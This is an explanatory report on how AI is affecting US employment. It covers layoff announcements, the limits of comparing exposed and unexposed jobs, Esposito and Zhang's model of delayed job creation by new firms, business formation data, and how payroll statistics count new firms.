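Employers also name AI as a reason when they announce job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, collects these announcements every month. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 per cent from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 per cent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November, 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

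These announcements show the reasons employers are willing to give for job cuts. They can overstate AI's role, because investors may prefer a story about efficiency to one about weak sales or too much hiring in 2021. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI spending caused the cuts but AI isn't doing the work. A useful test is whether the employer can name the tasks that have changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and Lightcast both tell employers that their plans need to name these tasks.

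The monthly figures also jump in a way that AI's abilities do not. November's count was more than 16 times October's, so October's was about 1,300 at most. A few large companies can determine a month's total, and some of their plans stretch over years. CFi.CN reports that Procter & Gamble plans to cut 20 to 30 per cent of its product-supply staff through automation by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that Challenger counted 41 per cent fewer announced job cuts overall in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. AI could therefore account for a growing share of layoffs even as the total falls.

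The announcements can also understate AI's role. Companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear bad publicity. More importantly, the announcements leave out jobs that companies never advertise, and the payroll evidence suggests that most of any effect comes through slower hiring. The 142,393 cuts equal a small share of US jobs, about 9 in every 10,000, but that figure excludes graduates whom employers would otherwise have hired.

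### Why a gap between jobs says little about the total

Like other difference-in-differences estimates, comparisons of exposed and unexposed workers cannot detect effects that are the same for both groups. These can include the effects of extra demand from AI investment.

The gap in growth between exposed jobs and other jobs isn't enough to determine whether total employment rose or fell. Suppose a country has 40 million exposed jobs and 60 million others. If exposed jobs fall by 2 per cent in a year and the others grow by 1 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap would be the same if exposed jobs stayed level and the others grew by 3 per cent, adding 1.8 million jobs, or if exposed jobs fell by 4 per cent and the others fell by 1 per cent, removing 2.2 million.

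Official statistics report total employment, which in the first case fell by 200,000 (800,000 jobs lost and 600,000 gained). But how much of that fall was due to AI depends on what employment would have been without it.

| Without AI, both groups would have | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on other jobs | AI's effect on total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown by 1% | −3% | None | −1.2 million |
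| Stayed the same | −2% | +1% | −200,000 |
| Fallen by 2% | None | +3% | +1.8 million |

*An invented example. The actual change in employment is the same in every row.*

In the last row, the economy would have been in a slump without AI, but spending on data centres kept builders and electricians in work, and their wages kept shops open. Comparing the two groups would give the same 3-point gap in each case. Economists call the unknown change in the comparison group the "missing intercept".

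The gap also counts people twice if they move from one group to the other, as when graduates who would have become programmers take shop jobs instead. The Census Bureau's paper found moves into lower-paying sectors, which suggests that this happens to some extent. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most but not all of the loss among young workers, whose total employment fell by about 2 per cent.

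Humlum and Vestergaard tried to estimate the missing intercept. They argue that firms using AI can affect other employers only if their own hiring, output or pay changes, so if none of these changed, any effect on other employers must be small. They also found that the 11 occupations they studied kept a stable share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, about 20 per cent. Their reasoning covers the effects of using chatbots but not the money companies spend on building AI, which goes to electricians and equipment makers whether or not office workers use the AI.

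*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, for a net gain of 3.7 million. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. They name interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible reasons for the gap. Their calculation has no comparison group, so it can't separate AI's effect from these other causes.

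More recently, total US employment has stopped growing. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A change of 6,000 is far too small for the payroll survey to distinguish from zero, and a single month's figure cannot show the cause.

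*Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the bank finds AI is weakening hiring in exposed industries, most of all for younger workers, while data-centre jobs offset some of the losses. Two weeks earlier, the Budget Lab had found no clear link between AI use and employment. Goldman also expects the boost to economic growth from AI infrastructure spending to peak by early 2027.

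If data-centre building slows after that, the relative measures could mislead in a new way. In the invented country, exposed jobs might keep falling by 2 per cent a year while other jobs stop growing because builders have less work. The gap would narrow from 3 percentage points to 2, which would look like an improvement, but the net loss of jobs would grow from 200,000 a year to 800,000.

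## Why can lost jobs appear in the statistics before new ones?

A company that already has customers can stop recruiting soon after it buys AI software. Someone who uses the same software to start a business may need years to build a product and find customers before hiring anyone. Esposito and Zhang argue that early employment figures can therefore make a new technology look worse for workers than it turns out to be. Both list an affiliation with micro1, an AI company with an interest in the conclusion that job losses are temporary.

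One example is a software firm that uses AI to answer support requests. The firm already has the requests and a standard for a good answer, so it can save staff time as soon as the system works. An entrepreneur can also write code faster with AI, but a working prototype still needs testing, approvals and buyers. Until it has them, the entrepreneur often works without a salary and so does not appear in payroll data.

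### What happened when computers spread

Esposito and Zhang looked for this sequence in US Census Bureau data on the age of firms. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while firms aged one to five lost a net 440,000 and older firms lost 520,000. Firms that entered in 1978 or later employed 2.6 million people in 1978 and 45.7 million in 1998, or 42 per cent of payroll. After five years, each year's new firms together still had about 80 per cent of their initial jobs, even after counting the jobs lost at firms that closed.

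These figures partly follow from how the groups are defined. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, because it starts from zero, and a group of old firms loses members every year without gaining any. Suppose a tenth of a town's restaurants close each year and the same number of equally large ones open. After twenty years, nearly nine in ten restaurant jobs would be at restaurants opened during that time, although the total number of jobs had not changed.

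To connect the pattern with technology, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries. They scored each one's exposure to automation from its mix of occupations in 1980 and from patents of the 1980s. The table shows the difference in employment associated with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of an industry's 1978 employment.

| Employer | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms from before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
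| Firms from 1977 or later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |
| All firms | −4.13 (2.13) | −3.46 (9.77) |

*Standard errors, which measure how far chance could move each estimate, are in brackets.*

The early loss at older firms is clear, but the later gain at newer firms is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the estimated gain is accurate, newer firms had replaced only about 63 per cent of the loss after twenty years.

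The early loss also coincided with a recession. Firms aged six or more lost 2.2 million jobs in 1982 and 2.7 million in 1983. Esposito and Zhang compare industries only within the same broad sector, which removes some of the recession's effect. But if the more automated industries in a sector were also more vulnerable to a recession, computers did not cause all of the loss.

### A model of the delay

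Esposito and Zhang also built a mathematical model in which a firm gives a task to AI when computing and a person's time to check the result cost less than paying someone to do the task. In the model, entrepreneurs' projects last about five years on average before they become products or their founders give up. Existing products also take time to reach more customers, so if AI makes it worthwhile to sell more, a firm needs about three and a half years to close half the gap between its current and ideal sales.

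The researchers then made computing 50 per cent more efficient and cut the basic effort of starting a project by 25 per cent. If the efficiency gain arrives at once, firms need less labour to produce what they already sell, and paid hours immediately fall by 4.6 per cent. Sales then grow, new products arrive, and paid hours recover after about three years. If the same gain spreads over seven years, growth almost keeps pace with the labour savings, so paid hours dip by only 0.23 per cent and recover in about seven years.

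| Time the gain takes to spread | Largest fall in paid hours | Years to recover | Years to recover if existing products cannot grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58% | 3.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 years | 1.09% | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| 5 years | 0.40% | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7.3 | 11.1 |

In the last column, new products alone take about eleven years to make up the loss. Recovery is faster in the main version because existing products also sell more, so startups are only part of the reason jobs return.

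If average hours stayed the same, a fall of 4.6 per cent would remove about 7.3 million US payroll jobs, and a fall of 0.23 per cent about 370,000. Spread over nearly four years, the smaller loss is about 8,000 jobs a month, far too few for the payroll survey to detect.

These numbers depend on Esposito and Zhang's assumptions, some of which are optimistic. AI's efficiency improves once in the model, whereas real AI keeps improving and could displace more work before employment has recovered from the first loss. The model also has no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can. In the sudden case, real wages fall by 9 per cent at first. If employers could not cut pay that fast, they would probably cut more jobs. The long-run result also depends on how people respond to being richer. If they take more of the gain as free time, paid hours are still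 0.5 per cent below their starting level after fifteen years, although people consume more.

Slow record-keeping could make the dip look worse than it is. Esposito and Zhang calculated how the dip would look if work in new activities reached payroll data one to three years late on average, because founders and contractors did it first. In the seven-year case, the dip would appear to be 0.6 to 1.0 per cent instead of 0.23 per cent, and the recovery would show up after about eight to twelve years instead of seven.

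### Job flows since ChatGPT

Esposito and Zhang repeated the industry comparison for generative AI, comparing industries by the share of their tasks that language models could speed up. For 72 industries, they added up the jobs gained at workplaces that opened and the net change in jobs at existing workplaces, including those that closed, from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. As a share of its 2019 employment, the average industry gained 16.2 per cent at workplaces that opened and lost 13.6 per cent at existing ones.

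Industries with exposure one standard deviation higher gained 0.2 points more at openings and lost 1.1 points more at existing workplaces. Both differences are much smaller than their standard errors of about 1.9 points. The overall difference was −0.85 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.8 to +1.1.

This result fits the seven-year version of the model, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that it would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. It is also consistent with a moderate loss of jobs. They conclude more firmly that AI did not cause a sudden loss as large as the one in the first row of the table, because total payrolls show no such drop.

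Openings are also a rough measure of new firms because they include new branches of existing companies and seasonal businesses that reopen. In the first quarter of 2026, opening workplaces added 1.48 million jobs, but only 949,000 were at workplaces with no employees in the previous four quarters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). In the same quarter, firms with fewer than 50 employees lost a net 67,000 jobs, while those with 250 or more gained a net 255,000. Many small firms are old, but a surge of hiring at new firms would not produce this pattern.

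### More new businesses, but how many hire?

Esposito and Zhang report that business formation has risen by 10 to 20 per cent in industries where AI can do more to help founders. The 20 per cent figure comes from Bena and colleagues, who counted new single-location firms in a commercial database. When they made a similar comparison using official applications for business tax numbers, the increase was 3.8 per cent. The official data group businesses into very broad industries, which may hide some of the effect, but the gap is a reason not to treat 20 per cent as settled. The additional firms in the commercial database were small, and the number of firms that started with more employees than their industry's median did not change.

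The 10 per cent figure comes from *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation. It used language models to identify the early tasks of starting a firm from business guides and case studies, then scored industries by how much AI can help with those tasks. After ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose by more than 10 per cent in higher-scoring industries. New firms in these industries were also more likely to survive and grew faster, which is the best evidence in these studies that jobs may follow. An earlier version with data to September 2023, Marchesi and Tang's *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, had already found a significant increase in firm formation.

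Esposito and Zhang applied the published scores to 27 industries. In the industries where AI helps founders most, job gains at opening establishments were about 5 points higher, a difference no larger than its standard error, but total employment was about 10 points lower. Esposito and Zhang attribute the lower total to other trends, such as weak retail employment and strong growth in health care.

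More people are applying for tax numbers to register businesses, but fewer applicants say they intend to hire. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, found that between October 2022 and March 2026 applications rose by 46 per cent in professional services, which is highly exposed to AI, and by 7 per cent in construction, which is not. Applications from people who already planned to pay wages fell overall. They fell less in more exposed sectors, but Gallacher's fitted line implies a drop of about 28 per cent in a sector with average exposure and about 5 per cent even in finance, the most exposed.

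Data from Product Hunt, a website where people present new products, also point to very small firms. *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examines more than 160,000 launches on the site. Solo founders accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase in launches after ChatGPT's release, but teams still dominated the top rankings.

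Some of this activity provides income without adding to payrolls. Esposito and Zhang note that the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 890,000. They multiply the increase in businesses by the ratio of average receipts per business ($57,600) to average pay per job ($68,300), which gives the equivalent of about 1.3 million payroll jobs. This estimate is probably too high, because receipts are sales before costs, and a new part-time business is likely to sell less than the average one. The figures also can't show how many of these businesses exist because of AI.

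### A ratio of new work to lost work

Esposito and Zhang propose tracking the balance with a net reinstatement ratio:

ratio = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours displaced from established work

Both parts of the ratio are measured from the same starting year. A ratio above 1 means the new activities use more paid labour than automation has removed. The ratio excludes unpaid founder time.

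| Hours a week | Year 3 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced from established work | 10 million | 20 million |
| Paid work in new activities | 3 million | 22 million |
| Part of that work on payrolls | 1 million | 16 million |
| Ratio | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Ratio from payroll data alone | 0.1 | 0.8 |

*An invented example.*

In year 8, new activities have more than replaced the lost work, but someone using only payroll data would conclude that a fifth of it had not been replaced.

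The ratio is hard to calculate because nobody observes the displaced hours. Researchers have to estimate how much work people would have done without AI. If the true number of displaced hours in year 8 were 30 million instead of 20 million, the ratio would be 0.73.

The ratio of new jobs to lost jobs depends heavily on how losses are counted. Esposito and Zhang estimate that job titles added to the census index after 1990 accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers in 2018. That is 2.92 times the 11.1 million jobs that shrinking occupations lost between 1990 and 2018, but 1.09 times the 29.6 million jobs by which occupations fell behind overall employment growth. Neither ratio isolates the effect of technology.

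### How monthly payroll figures treat new firms

A new workplace can't enter the monthly US payroll survey until at least a year after its first hire, according to *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026). Until then, the figures rely on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of openings and closures. The Bureau measures growth only at businesses that responded in both months and in effect assumes that the others grew at the same rate, which treats jobs at new businesses as roughly replacing those at businesses that closed. Because new businesses usually add more jobs than that, the Bureau then adds a forecast based on about five years of tax records.

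Suppose employment at responding businesses rises by 0.1 per cent in an industry with 10 million jobs, a gain of 10,000. If the forecast adds 5,000, the estimated gain is 15,000 before seasonal adjustment. If startups too new for the survey unexpectedly hire another 20,000 people, the estimate is still 15,000.

Decker found that this forecast made up more than 70 per cent of the private job gains that the Bureau first published for the year to March 2025. Since January 2026, the Bureau has also used job growth in its current survey to adjust the forecast. The adjustment should help when job growth at new and established businesses speeds up or slows down together. If AI made established firms shrink while new ones grew, as Esposito and Zhang expect, the adjustment could lower the forecast when it should rise.

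The Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its employment figures each year using tax records. This benchmark revision brings in actual business openings and closures and corrects sampling errors, according to the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026). The latest preliminary revision lowers employment in March 2026 by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 per cent, and private employment by 178,000, according to the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026). The Bureau will publish the final figure in February 2027. Revisions over the past ten years averaged 0.2 per cent, ignoring their direction.

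The final revisions for 2024 and 2025 cut 598,000 and 898,000 jobs (Sheehan, 2026, *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*). If the monthly survey were missing a wave of hiring at startups, the revisions should tend to be upward. Other errors also affect the revisions, but these cuts are not evidence that new firms have been hiring more than the monthly figures show. Tax records leave out self-employed founders and contractors, however, so the revisions can't capture their work.

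### When would the jobs have to arrive?

New firms may hire fewer people as AI spreads than they did when computers spread. Firms with computers still needed people to write software and answer phones, and AI can do some of both. If new firms start with a quarter fewer employees, it takes a third more of them to create the same number of jobs. So far, though, new startups have roughly offset the job losses at existing ones, according to Gupta and colleagues.

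The claim that jobs will come later also needs a date after which it can be judged wrong. Esposito and Zhang's model implies one, although they do not present it as a forecast. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the seven-year version reaches its low point in the second half of 2026 and recovers in the second half of 2029. With a recording delay of up to three years, the recovery could appear in payroll data as late as 2034.

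Those dates depend on the starting year. Counting from the arrival of capable AI agents in 2025 could push the deadline back by two or three years, and each better generation of AI would be a reason to push it back again. The computer era does not provide a firm deadline either, because after twenty years the gain at newer firms in the more automated industries was still statistically indistinguishable from zero.
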